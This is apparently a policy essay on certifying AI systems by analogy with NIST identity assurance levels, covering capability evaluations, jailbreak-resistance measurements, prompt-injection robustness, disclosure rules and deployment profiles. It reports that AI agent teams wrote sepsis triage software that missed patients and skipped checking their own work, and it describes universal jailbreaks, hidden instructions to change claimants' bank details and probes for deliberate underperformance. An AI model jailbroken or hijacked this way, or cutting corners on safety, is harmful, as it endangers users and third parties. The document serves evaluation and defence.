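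The certified model doesn't improve during that year, because its weights stay the same. A certificate that records the model's failure on particular tasks under particular conditions remains true, but one that describes the model as near the frontier, or as needing the strictest class of safeguards, may be wrong within months. The practical meaning of an absolute result can also change, because people learn how to get more from an old model and can connect it to tools, or to newer models, that didn't exist at the time of the test. A buyer may also apply the result to the developer's next model, for which it provides little evidence.

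Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and roughly doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. By early March, Cotra described the benchmark as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solved too many of its tasks for the rest to distinguish between them. The interval for Opus 4.6 spanned a factor of 12, which is more than a year of growth at the current rate. Longer tasks would narrow it, but timing two experts on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, and the newest models might saturate those tasks too.

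### Claims with boundaries

One good response is to claim less. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings and the conditions under which the findings hold. For example, a report could state that four testers worked for three weeks with the filters off, were able to retrain the model, and failed to get a working attack on any of 20 named targets. This is a narrower claim than "the model cannot carry out a cyberattack", and an outsider could check it against the logs. The reader would still have to judge what it implies about a more determined attacker.

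Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft, go further and tie each claim to one deployed system. Their Profile describes the scope of deployment *D* as:

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is how independently the system acts, O is the setting in which it works, A⁺ and A⁻ are the kinds of action it may and may not take, and C is the set of controls around it. For the benefits agency's assistant, the Profile might state that it answers claimants' questions and looks up the status of claims, that it never changes bank details, and that a caseworker approves every letter it drafts. Each part can be false. The claim about actions fails if the assistant's account has permission to change bank details, even if it has never done so. The claim about approval fails if the records show caseworkers approving all the letters without really reviewing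 them. One failed safety requirement blocks the Profile, however well the system performs on average.

The Profile has three levels of evidence. At Level 1, the institution compiles evidence from its own records. At Level 2, the institution tests the system in the environment where the system runs, and at Level 3, an independent assessor runs the same tests. The Profile keeps scope separate from the strength of the evidence, so a buyer can see both.

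This works by replacing a claim about what the model can do with a claim about what the system is able and allowed to do in one setting. The benefits agency probably needs that most, but it helps much less with a general-purpose model that millions of people use for their own purposes. Hsu and colleagues concede that one Profile would be too broad to mean much for a whole platform, where teams keep building new agents with different tools. They propose that platforms instead set a ceiling on what any agent can do.

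### Margins, trials with people and safety cases

Developers can also leave a safety margin by acting well before a model reaches the dangerous level. Suppose a developer tests every six months and wants stronger safeguards in place before any model reaches a 40-hour horizon. If the horizons of new models double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of 3.2 between tests. If the measurement might also be too low by a factor of 2.3, the developer would need to act at 40 ÷ (3.2 × 2.3), or about 5.4 hours. Public models passed that point some time ago. A margin wide enough to cover the uncertainty can therefore trigger safeguards so early that the developer will want to argue that the threshold shouldn't apply. Fithian's result also means that the same margin in hours can represent very different amounts of progress.

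Trials with people come closer to measuring harm. Researchers give one group a model and another group only ordinary resources such as a search engine, then compare how many in each group complete a safe stand-in for a dangerous task. This measures the help the model adds, which a benchmark score can't do. The trials have to be large, though. Suppose 10% of people succeed without the model and 20% succeed with it. With 50 people in each group, the researchers would expect about five successes against ten, a difference that could easily be chance. They would need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this doubling. A small trial that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless. Results from novices in a short trial may also reveal little about what experts could do with months to work.

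A safety case can combine these kinds of evidence and state what each part of the argument depends on. Once the model starts to pass the relevant tests, the developer can switch from arguing that the model is incapable of causing harm to arguing that control measures would prevent it. The structure makes a weak part of the argument easier to find, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence. A safety case that relied on the isolation of Anthropic's test environment would have remained wrong until someone checked the connection.

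### What an assessor could still check

NIST defines its identity levels mostly by method, and that part of the template transfers better than the idea of a level of incapability. A standard for capability evaluations could require testers to:

- confirm from inside the test environment what the model can reach, before and during each run
- run each test a stated minimum number of times
- have experts review the tasks that the model fails, in case the test is at fault
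- check whether the model has already seen the answers
- search the logs for cheating and signs of deliberate underperformance
- record the time, tools, access and further training that went into elicitation

An assessor could confirm each of these steps without knowing the model's true ability. Parts of the list already exist in practice. METR's checklist for OpenAI is an early example, and Anthropic now sets requirements that partners must meet before running unreleased models without the safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's changes to test security.

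Publishing the requirements would help for the same reason it did with Login.gov, where inspectors only had to compare the service with the text. If a published rule had required testers to confirm isolation, an assessor could have reported the missing check at Anthropic's partner before any model reached a real company. The rules would need regular revision, since nobody had thought to test for the situation behind the Mythos 5 incident. A level based on them would show how thoroughly someone had tested a particular version of a model, and the certificate would have to list the test result separately.

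## Why adversarial testing does not yield a stable level

A model that can do something dangerous may still be safe to offer if its safeguards keep people from using that ability. Adversarial testers try to find out whether the safeguards work. When laboratories test identity checks, they define the types of attack beforehand and can repeat them as often as they like. They can therefore measure how often a check accepts an impostor, and NIST can set limits such as one false match in 10,000. Testers of AI safeguards can count failures too, but their count predicts much less reliably what the next attacker will achieve.

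### How much a clean run can prove

Suppose a laboratory tries *n* impostors and the product rejects them all. The true failure rate could still be above zero, as with the clean tests of the benefits agency's rule on bank details. If the trials are independent, the 95% upper bound is the rate *p* that satisfies:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

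upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the laboratory needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If it sees one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, and it needs about 47,000 trials.

Face-matching laboratories can reach such numbers because a computer can compare every volunteer with every other. But the comparisons aren't fully independent. In the Department of Homeland Security's 2025 tests, one vendor's 250,000 comparisons came from at most 1,632 volunteers, so the same faces must have appeared many times. The real uncertainty is therefore larger than the formula gives. The result is still relevant to ordinary use, because most impostors who aren't trying to look like their victims will be similar to the volunteers.

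### An attacker who keeps trying

An attacker needs only one success. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is about 50% after 6,900 attempts, 63% after 10,000, and 95% after 30,000. The laboratory also needed about 30,000 trials without a failure, because both calculations use the same equation.

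Identity providers can accept a 1 in 10,000 chance that a guess succeeds because they can limit the number of guesses. NIST requires them to disable an authenticator after 100 consecutive failures, which leaves a guesser with about a 1% chance of success. AI developers can also close suspicious accounts, but an attacker can spread attempts over many accounts. If a developer has published the model's weights, the attacker can run a private copy, where no one counts the attempts.

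OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that robustness to indirect prompt injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% on OpenAI's tests. In these attacks, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. If every attack were independent and equally likely to work, an attacker would previously have had an even chance of succeeding at least once after 18 attempts and would now need about 330. That is a big improvement, but a computer can make 330 attempts quickly.

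### Attackers who learn from refusals

The 63% figure assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts to get past AI safeguards aren't, so it is not a forecast. Sending the same request 10,000 times may produce 10,000 refusals for the same reason, while an attacker who learns from each refusal can do much better than independent attempts would.

An attacker's odds can also change abruptly if he finds a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on many different requests. Testers look for these in particular. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI research non-profit FAR.AI, uses a strict definition that requires the attack to succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. An attacker who begins with a 1 in 10,000 chance per attempt could therefore have a better than 75% chance once he has found one.

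Testers have no fixed set of inputs to sample from, because a prompt can be almost any text, in any language, spread over a long conversation. Suppose that one prompt in a billion gets past a safeguard. A random test of 30,000 prompts would have a 99.997% chance of finding none, and the testers could correctly report a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. But that rate would apply to randomly chosen prompts, and attackers choose prompts they expect to work.

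OpenAI tests for both situations. In one evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, it used a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training data, to check whether Astra had learned only to recognise familiar attacks. The older models did worse, which OpenAI considers unsurprising because the attackers had targeted them. Part of Astra's lead may therefore reflect which models the attackers had practised on.

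In the other evaluation, automated attackers read the model's answers and adjust their approach over several turns. OpenAI reports the results by attacker budget. With a budget of *n* attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is closer to what a real defender faces, and it is a much harder test at high budgets. Both evaluations leave out the filters that OpenAI uses in its products, so they measure only one layer of protection.

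Fixed tests of safeguards also become less useful over time, as capability benchmarks do. OpenAI has retired two older prompt-injection tests because recent models do too well on them, and GPT-6 Astra already scores 99.99% on a newer test of whether users can override higher-priority instructions. A score that high may mean the safeguard is very strong, or it may mean the test contains only attacks the developer already knows how to stop. In November 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a case study on how the choice of attacks can also make evaluations of monitors misleading.

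Identity testing has the same problem with forged media, but for AI safeguards nearly every serious attack is of the adaptive kind.

### How long safeguards last against experts

The effort needed to defeat a safeguard is a more informative measure, and the best public evidence on it comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of testing. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute found some way around the safeguards of every system it tested, but the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase.

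Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, while those for other harmful content took ten minutes. Developers presumably put their strongest safeguards where they fear the worst harm, so a single figure for a whole model could be wrong by a factor of 30 for a particular use.

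More capable models aren't necessarily harder to jailbreak. In Davies's data, scores on capability benchmarks explain only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). He attributes gains in resistance to engineering investment. He also found that models with published weights were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reports that Davies's team obtained hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, close to the seven hours Davies had reported the previous December. The model, the subject and the testers' own tools may all have differed between the two tests, so the similar times don't show that safeguards had stopped improving.

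FAR.AI measures an attacker's effort in money. In July 2026 it tested four leading models under identical conditions, using several hundred thousand prompts and a toolkit that automatically combines known types of attack. For each model, it estimated how much an attacker using the toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
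| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all subjects; $24 for cyberattacks alone |

A difference of more than a hundredfold matters despite the uncertainty in each estimate. The test separates the top two models much less well, because their true costs could be $15,000 and $1.5 million. The figures also assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert who learned from what worked could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

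Developers often report their own results in a different unit, such as the share of requests a model refuses. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is good evidence of progress from one OpenAI model to the next, but nobody can convert these percentages into hours or dollars to compare Astra with a competitor's model. GPT-5.6 Sol is also one of the two models that FAR.AI's toolkit failed to break, despite its lower refusal rate in OpenAI's test. The two organisations used different attacks, and OpenAI chose prompts that were meant to be hard.

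### Anthropic's pause on new releases

Even safeguards that compare well with competitors' may be too weak for the next model. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports the aim as making sure that safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. (The training delay in the headline of Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, is a separate measure.)

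Four months earlier, Claude Fable 5 had been one of the two best-defended models in FAR.AI's comparison. Both judgements can be right, because FAR.AI compared Anthropic's safeguards with those of other companies, while Anthropic had to consider what harm people could do with a more capable model. A jailbreak cost of $14,000 may be an adequate deterrent if the model gives slightly better advice than a search engine, but not if the model can plan and carry out an attack that would otherwise need a team of specialists.

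The same level of resistance can be enough one year and too little the next, even if nobody finds a new attack. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of misuse depends on developers' safeguards and how they test them. The pause is a serious and probably expensive response to that risk, but it is voluntary, and Anthropic decides when the filters are good enough. It also applies to new models, so customers can't take it as a judgement on the models they already use.

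### One failure that many people can use

A thief who steals a woman's phone and password usually gets into one account. He has to steal another phone to get into her neighbour's account. But a universal jailbreak can work for anyone with access to the model, and the person who found it can share it with almost no effort.

Sharing jailbreaks raises the expected harm even if each person's chance of finding one stays the same. Suppose 1,000 people try to get dangerous help from a model, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a jailbreak. If none of them share their methods, one succeeds on average. If anyone who succeeds tells the rest, there is a 63% chance that all 1,000 succeed, so the average rises to about 630. A test that reported only the individual success rate would give the same result in both cases. Srivastava has assessors record shared causes of failure when they judge how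 widely a consequence could spread, which would at least alert readers to this difference.

Identity failures can be correlated too. Software that forges a convincing face or passport works on more than one application, and a blind spot in a provider's document checker affects every applicant. Intruders targeted hundreds of thousands of accounts at the IRS's Get Transcript service, using much the same method on each. NIST designed even IAL1 to limit attacks that criminals can carry out on a large scale. The difference from AI is one of degree, because a criminal with good forgery software still needs a real person's details for each account, and every new application gives the provider another chance to detect the fraud.

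A developer that hosts its own model can repair a safeguard for everyone at once, whereas an identity provider that improves its checks still has to find the impostors who got through earlier. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. But some harm from a jailbreak is harder to undo. An agency can close a fraudulent account and try to recover the money, but a developer can't take back instructions that someone has already read or repair copies of a model whose weights people have downloaded.

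An attacker can also switch to another model. FAR.AI argues that safety across the industry depends heavily on the weakest frontier model available, since a person refused by one model will probably try others. An agency that accepts several login services has the same problem, but it can drop a weak service, while an AI developer has no control over its competitors. A high tier for one model is therefore better evidence about that developer's safeguards than about how hard it is to get dangerous help.

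### Tiers based on the attacker's effort

Testers could grade a safeguard by how much effort it takes to defeat, instead of certifying that it is secure. RAND's security levels for model weights already work this way. For safeguards, a tier would specify the attackers' skill, time, money and access. For example, it might require that three experts with ordinary customer accounts, each working for 40 hours and spending up to $5,000, fail to find a universal jailbreak for biological weapons. If the experts succeeded after 11 hours, the testers would report that time along with the failed test.

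GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* sketches such a system. It would combine results from different parts of a deployment into "safeguard levels", which readers could use to judge whether the protection is adequate against different types of attacker. The proposal is preliminary. Current evaluations mostly cover safeguards in the model itself and leave out much of the protection around it, such as access controls and monitoring after release.

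Grading a safeguard by the effort needed to break it answers the main objection to awarding a pass, which is that a persistent attacker will probably succeed eventually. It also lets a relying party compare the grade with the threats it faces. A safeguard that withstands experts for six hours may be adequate against a casual attacker but nearly useless against a state.

The time an expert needs to defeat a safeguard is hard to measure precisely. Suppose one expert succeeds after six hours, and assume the chance of success is the same in every hour of work. The average time for similar experts could then be anywhere from about 1.6 to 237 hours, with 95% confidence. If five experts worked separately and averaged six hours, the range would narrow to about 3 to 18 hours, but it would still be unclear whether the safeguard belonged above or below a tier boundary at ten hours. Experts also learn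 as they work, so the chance of success probably isn't constant, and the true uncertainty may be larger.

Test results also depend on how much access testers have. For one set of tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the UK institute prototypes of its safeguard systems, versions of models without some of their guardrails, and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. It also switched off some safeguards and enforcement so that testers could examine the parts separately. This is a good way to find weaknesses before criminals do, but a weakness that testers find in six hours with such access could take an outsider weeks to find, or not much longer than six hours if the extra information turned out to be unnecessary.

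Safeguards vary even among ordinary customer accounts. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, so a tester with a clean record faces different safeguards from an attacker whom OpenAI already suspects.

Automation can also make test results measured in hours of effort out of date. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such a tool spread, work that used to take an expert a day might take a novice an afternoon of computing. The old result would still be an accurate record of the testers' effort, but it would no longer reflect the effort attackers need.

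The most serious limitation is that attacks can be reused. Effort to failure measures the work the first attacker has to do. If he publishes his method and the developer doesn't notice, the next attacker needs only the time it takes to copy it. A safeguard graded at seven hours could take only a few minutes to break the next day, even though the model hasn't changed. An effort-based tier is therefore reliable only while nobody has shared a working attack, or while the developer fixes attacks faster than they spread.

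### What an effort-based tier would need

The tiers would first need standard attacker budgets, so that "40 hours" meant the same thing in two reports. Each budget would have to specify the number of testers, their experience, the tools they may use, their spending limit, the access they get, and what counts as success. FAR.AI's threshold of three quarters of harmful requests is one possible definition of success. Counting any single harmful answer as success would produce much shorter times. Each test should also use several separate teams, for the statistical reason above, and report the result for each subject, because an average of five hours for one subject and ten minutes for another would describe neither.

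They would also need to report mistaken refusals. A chatbot that refuses every question about biology will withstand attackers with any budget, but it is no use to a biologist. GovAI recommends publishing how often safeguards block harmless prompts alongside how well they stop harmful ones, which would serve the same purpose as measuring how many genuine applicants an identity check rejects.

Retesting is the second requirement, and SecureBio's testing of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that it would have to be frequent. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, got access to an early version on 26 October 2026. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), with its biological filters switched off, the model rarely refused the requests in one test, unlike earlier models. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. SecureBio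 delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release.

The versions with full production safeguards had refused the requests throughout, so someone who tested only those would have missed that one layer of protection was barely working and that the product depended on the others. A grade for the model's own safeguards would have become wrong within a few weeks, in this case because the safeguards had improved.

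A model's defences can also get worse from one version to the next. In September, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its most robust frontier model. When it released GPT-6.2 less than three months later, it reported "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and said it had adjusted when the new models refuse high-risk requests (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). A customer who assumed that new versions are never less well defended would have been wrong, at least until OpenAI made the adjustment.

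Developers can rerun old attacks after every change with little effort, and OpenAI already does this. Reruns catch old weaknesses that have returned, but testers must search again to find new ones. A sensible rule might require these reruns after every change, and a full test with the standard budget after a new model, a major change to the filters or the discovery of a new type of attack. GovAI's report also recommends separate results for each major way of offering a model, because the same model can have different safeguards on different platforms. The benefits agency would need a test of its own assistant in any case, because a tier for biological weapons is no evidence that the assistant will ignore a hidden instruction to change a claimant's bank details.

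The third requirement is a set of rules for disclosing failures, which may be the hardest to design. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers who find jailbreaks have no safe and reliable way to report them to developers. Some may therefore not report them, and developers can't fix flaws they don't know about. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for researchers and auditors who work in good faith and follow established practices. Without that protection, a tier would partly reflect how willing people were to report failures.

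Publishing every detail immediately would let others use the attack, but if nobody outside the company knew about it, agencies would keep relying on a tier that no longer applied. The developer could receive the details privately, while the body that issued the tier immediately told relying parties that someone had defeated the safeguard, how much effort it took and which deployments it affected. The tier would be suspended until a retest showed the fix worked. Researchers could publish more once the fix was in place, unless the same method still worked on other companies' models.

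FAR.AI suggests a more modest use of adversarial testing. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards lists attacks that a frontier model should withstand, based on defences that other developers already use. A model that fails is open to attacks that competitors can stop, though passing doesn't certify that a model is secure. An agency could reasonably make passing a condition of purchase, since the requirement is clear and a failure is easy to demonstrate. The list would still have to grow as people found new attacks, so a model that passed version 1.0 might fail the next version without having changed.

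## How an AI tier could pass from developer to deployer and stay current

The developer of the benefits agency's language model tested it before the agency added its own instructions, tools and data. The agency has to rely on another organisation's check, as it does when an outside identity provider handles its logins.

In federation, the identity provider sends the agency a signed assertion, for example that a user logged in with two factors, and nothing on the agency's website changes that fact. A developer's test result is less likely to hold once it reaches the agency, because the agency alters the system the developer tested. A model that refused harmful requests in the laboratory may act differently once it can edit payment records and reads documents from strangers.

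AI assurance would therefore need two statements, while federation needs one. The developer would sign a statement about the model, and the agency would use it as evidence for its own statement about the assistant as configured. The agency's officials and auditors could rely on that second statement. Hsu and colleagues take this view in their Agent Reliability Profiles, where a vendor's assessment can go into the file supporting a Profile but can't replace a claim about the deployed system.

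A contract could serve as the equivalent of federation's trust agreement, for instance by requiring the developer to announce changes to the model. A signature shows who issued a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true. GSA's claim that Login.gov met IAL2 would still have been false if it had been signed.

There may also be a platform between the developer and the final agent. Several large American banks have built platforms on which their staff create their own agents. Hsu and colleagues would give the platform its own Profile and let each agent inherit the platform's controls by naming that Profile and its version. An independent assessor could then examine the platform once instead of every agent. But if the platform's claim fails, the Profile of every agent built on it is void. An agency with 40 agents on one platform would lose all 40 Profiles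 at once. That is the right result, since all 40 agents share the fault, but officials would face strong pressure to decide that the fault was minor.

### Four ways to audit the wrong thing

An auditor can be right about one system and still mislead people who rely on the finding. Brundage and colleagues name four kinds of this abstraction error, in which someone treats a finding about a part as if it established the risk of the whole.

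"Portfolio blindness" means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system. A developer has many models and versions at once, including internal research models, previews for partners and variants for particular customers. An audit of the public chatbot may be accurate, but the benefits agency may be using a customised version with different guardrails.

"Configuration drift" happens when somebody relaxes a filter, connects a new tool or changes which requests go to which model after the audit, even though the models themselves stay the same. If the agency lets its assistant search the web in March, a February test using hidden instructions in claimants' documents no longer covers everything the assistant reads.

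Testing the parts of a system separately doesn't establish whether the whole is safe. Parts that are safe on their own can be unsafe together. For example, a model might refuse a harmful request in a chat but carry it out with tools as a series of innocent-looking steps. Strong controls can also keep the risk low when the model itself is worrying.

The fourth error is a mismatch of security boundaries. A developer may protect its public service well but leave its training systems or stored weights exposed. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

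They conclude that auditors should examine the company as a whole. That makes sense for an auditor with access, but a benefits agency can't audit its supplier's data centres. The agency can check that the audited version is the one it received, keep a record of its own configuration, and test the assembled assistant. Those steps deal with most of the first three errors. For the fourth, it has to rely on what others tell it, although stolen weights endanger the public more than they endanger the agency's claimants.

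### When each agent is safe and the team is not

Recent experiments provide some measurements of the third error. In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found across 12 tasks that teams of AI agents met business goals better than single agents but were less aligned. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) then investigated why.

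In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a condition that is fatal in this exercise if missed. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions asked for software that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. Nobody could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 people, and the average cost could not be lower than:

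(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice. They compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. They ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A customer therefore couldn't have predicted how a team would behave from a developer's result for a single agent, or from a result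 for the same team on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their assigned module. They were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Across all five models, the single agent outscored the team by about 24 points, which fell to about four once the researchers accounted for those three behaviours.

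Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to have the project manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one agent responsible for the finished product's safety, with authority to change anyone's work. With both changes, teams behaved roughly like single agents on most models, though Opus 4.6 still fell eight points short on the news task.

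These results call for caution, partly because all the models were Anthropic's. The goals were designed to conflict, so the teams were partly choosing thrift over safety, and a customer could have told them which came first. The evidence on responsibility comes from another AI model that read the transcripts. It already knew how each run had ended, which may have biased its judgement, although it had to quote evidence for each finding. The same three behaviours explained the gap much less well on the news task.

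An assurance statement should probably treat a team of agents as a different system from any one of its members. Hsu and colleagues want a Profile to record how the agents communicate and which of them may delegate to others. They also point out that a team can do things that none of its members has permission to do. For example, one agent might retrieve an account number, a second might prepare a payment and a third might submit it.

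### What the two statements would contain

The developer and the agency would have to cover the same headings, because the agency needs to see where the developer's evidence stops.

| | Developer's statement about the model | Agency's statement about the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Exact model version, and whether customers receive the same one | Model version, instructions, tools, data sources, number and roles of agents |
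| Configuration | Filters and monitoring in use during each test | Filters, approval steps, and the accounts and permissions each agent holds |
| Permitted uses | Uses that the tests covered, and uses the developer forbids | Actions the assistant may take, and actions it may not |
| Tests | Who tested, for how long, with what access, and the results | Tests of the assembled system, including the ones it failed |
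| Expiry | A fixed date | A date no later than the developer's |
| Cancelling events | A new version, weaker filters or a working jailbreak | Any change to the rows above, or the end of the developer's statement |

An Agent Reliability Profile already contains most of the right-hand column. For a deployment *D*, Hsu and colleagues write it as:

P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}

S(D) is the scope, which covers the system's autonomy, setting, actions and controls. E is the evidence, F the pass-or-fail requirements, and V the period and conditions of validity. I identifies the issuer, the system and the method, and includes the signatures.

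The Profile also records whether each important entry was measured, read from the running system, taken from a signed document, vouched for by a named person, or not supported by any evidence. If the agency's policy gives the assistant read-only access but the assistant's account can edit records, the Profile has to show the conflict.

The evidence can be stronger for some parts of the scope than for others, so the Profile reports a level from 1 to 3 for each part and uses the lowest as its headline:

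headline level = min {autonomy, setting, actions, controls}

If an independent assessor has tested the actions and controls (Level 3), the agency has tested the setting (Level 2), and nobody has tested whether caseworkers actually review the drafts (Level 1), the headline is Level 1, the lowest of the four values. Using the minimum is fairer here than in Kim and colleagues' checklist, because all four values measure the strength of evidence.

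The claim's narrow bounds make it testable, but they exclude fairness and the adequacy of cybersecurity. The agency would have to find out separately whether its letters were harder to understand for people who speak little English. A Profile also cannot show what else the developer is running or how well it guards its weights.

### When a statement should lapse

An agency uses a login assertion within minutes, but it might rely on an AI statement for weeks. Brundage and colleagues want certificates to stay valid only while the assumptions behind them hold, and to drop automatically to a lower status when something material changes. They would check faster-changing things more often. Auditors might review a company's governance once or twice a year and its models at each release, while software monitored the configuration continuously.

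They admit that nobody has agreed on what counts as a material change. Hsu and colleagues suggest that a Profile would ordinarily lapse if the system moved into a new setting, became able to take more consequential kinds of action, lost a critical control or changed how its agents delegate work. A change to the model or its surrounding software would also end the Profile if it could alter the behaviour the tests covered. In their two worked examples, the Profile lasts a month at most.

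A strict rule would cancel statements constantly. Suppose an assistant has five components, and each changes on average once every two months. If the changes are independent, the assistant changes about every 12 days, and the chance that a statement survives a month without any change is:

P(no change in a month) = e^(−5 × 0.5) ≈ 8%

If an agency had to retest everything after every change, it would soon look for reasons to call its changes immaterial. Srivastava proposes that a change cancel only the evidence that depends on the changed component. Each piece of evidence therefore lists the exact configuration it came from and the components it depends on. If the agency switched to a new model, its tests of the assistant's answers would lapse. Its test of the server rule that blocks changes to bank details would remain valid, because that rule doesn't depend on the model.

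This seems the most workable approach, but it depends on a correct map of what affects what. In the team experiments, researchers kept the model the same and changed only how agents divided the work, yet safety fell sharply with some models. Someone drawing the map could easily have marked the division of labour as irrelevant to safety.

Cancellation must also reach the people who rely on the statement. Identity systems have a standard for this, OpenID Shared Signals, which lets one organisation tell another that a credential is no longer valid. A similar message could suspend an AI statement, provided the agency's software checked for it before letting the assistant act.

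### An illustration: letters and payments

*This example is invented, including its ratings, grades and figures.*

The benefits agency wants an AI agent to do two jobs. One is to read a claimant's file and draft letters, and the other is to change the bank account that receives her payments. The agency rates the harm from an error separately for each set of permissions, as NIST does for each group of users, and bases the tier on the category with the worst harm.

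| Category of harm | Drafting letters | Changing payments |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption of the agency's mission | Low | Moderate |
| Damage to reputation or trust | Low | Moderate |
| Information reaching the wrong people | Moderate | Moderate |
| Lost money or new liabilities | Moderate | High |
| Safety, health or the environment | Low | Moderate |
| Overall | Moderate | High |

The agency makes these ratings as if its safeguards didn't exist. A caseworker is supposed to read every letter, but a woman wrongly told that her benefit had ended could lose several months' money if the caseworker missed the mistake. Srivastava likewise never lets a control lower the rating of the harm it guards against.

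As with groups of users, separate ratings for two agents are valid only if neither agent can gain the other's access. If the agents share an account, or if one can send instructions to the other, the agency should rate the pair as high.

It then sets two further requirements on separate scales. Safeguards have grades A to C, and each grade includes the one before:

- **A:** the agent can open only the records its task needs, and the agency logs every action
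- **B:** software outside the model blocks forbidden actions, and a caseworker approves each result
- **C:** the claimant confirms the change with a phishing-resistant login, a daily cap limits the number of changes, and a holding period lets the agency reverse them

The agency uses the Profile's levels for evidence. It requires grade B and Level 2 (its own tests) for letters, and grade C and Level 3 (an independent assessor's tests) for payments.

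Much of the protection in grade C comes from the cap on daily changes. If the agent handled 2,000 changes a day and got 1% of them wrong, a fault that went unnoticed for 30 days would affect 600 claimants. With a cap of 50 changes a day, the same fault would affect 15. If an attacker took over the agent completely, the cap would limit the damage to 50 claimants a day.

The agency has built the grade C safeguards, but only its own staff have tested them. The staff made 300 improper attempts to change bank details, and none succeeded. By the rule of three, that supports a failure rate below about 1%. The agency's limit for payments is 0.1%, and supporting that would take about 3,000 attempts with no successes. Its acceptance statement, modelled on the record NIST requires for identity levels, might read as follows.

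| Acceptance statement | |
|---|---|
| System | Claims agent, release 4, on one fixed model version; one drafting agent and one payment agent, with separate accounts |
| Harm | Letters moderate; payments high |
| Safeguards | Letters need B and have B; payments need C and have C |
| Evidence | Letters need Level 2 and have Level 2; payments need Level 3 and have Level 2 |
| Decision | The agent may draft letters. It may not change payments until an independent assessor completes 3,000 attempts without a failure |
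| Forbidden actions | Sending letters, starting or stopping payments, creating other agents |
| Compensating control | A contract translator approves letters in languages that no caseworker reads |
| Remaining risk | Caseworkers may approve drafts without reading them; translators may not know the benefit rules |
| Expiry | 30 days after signature |
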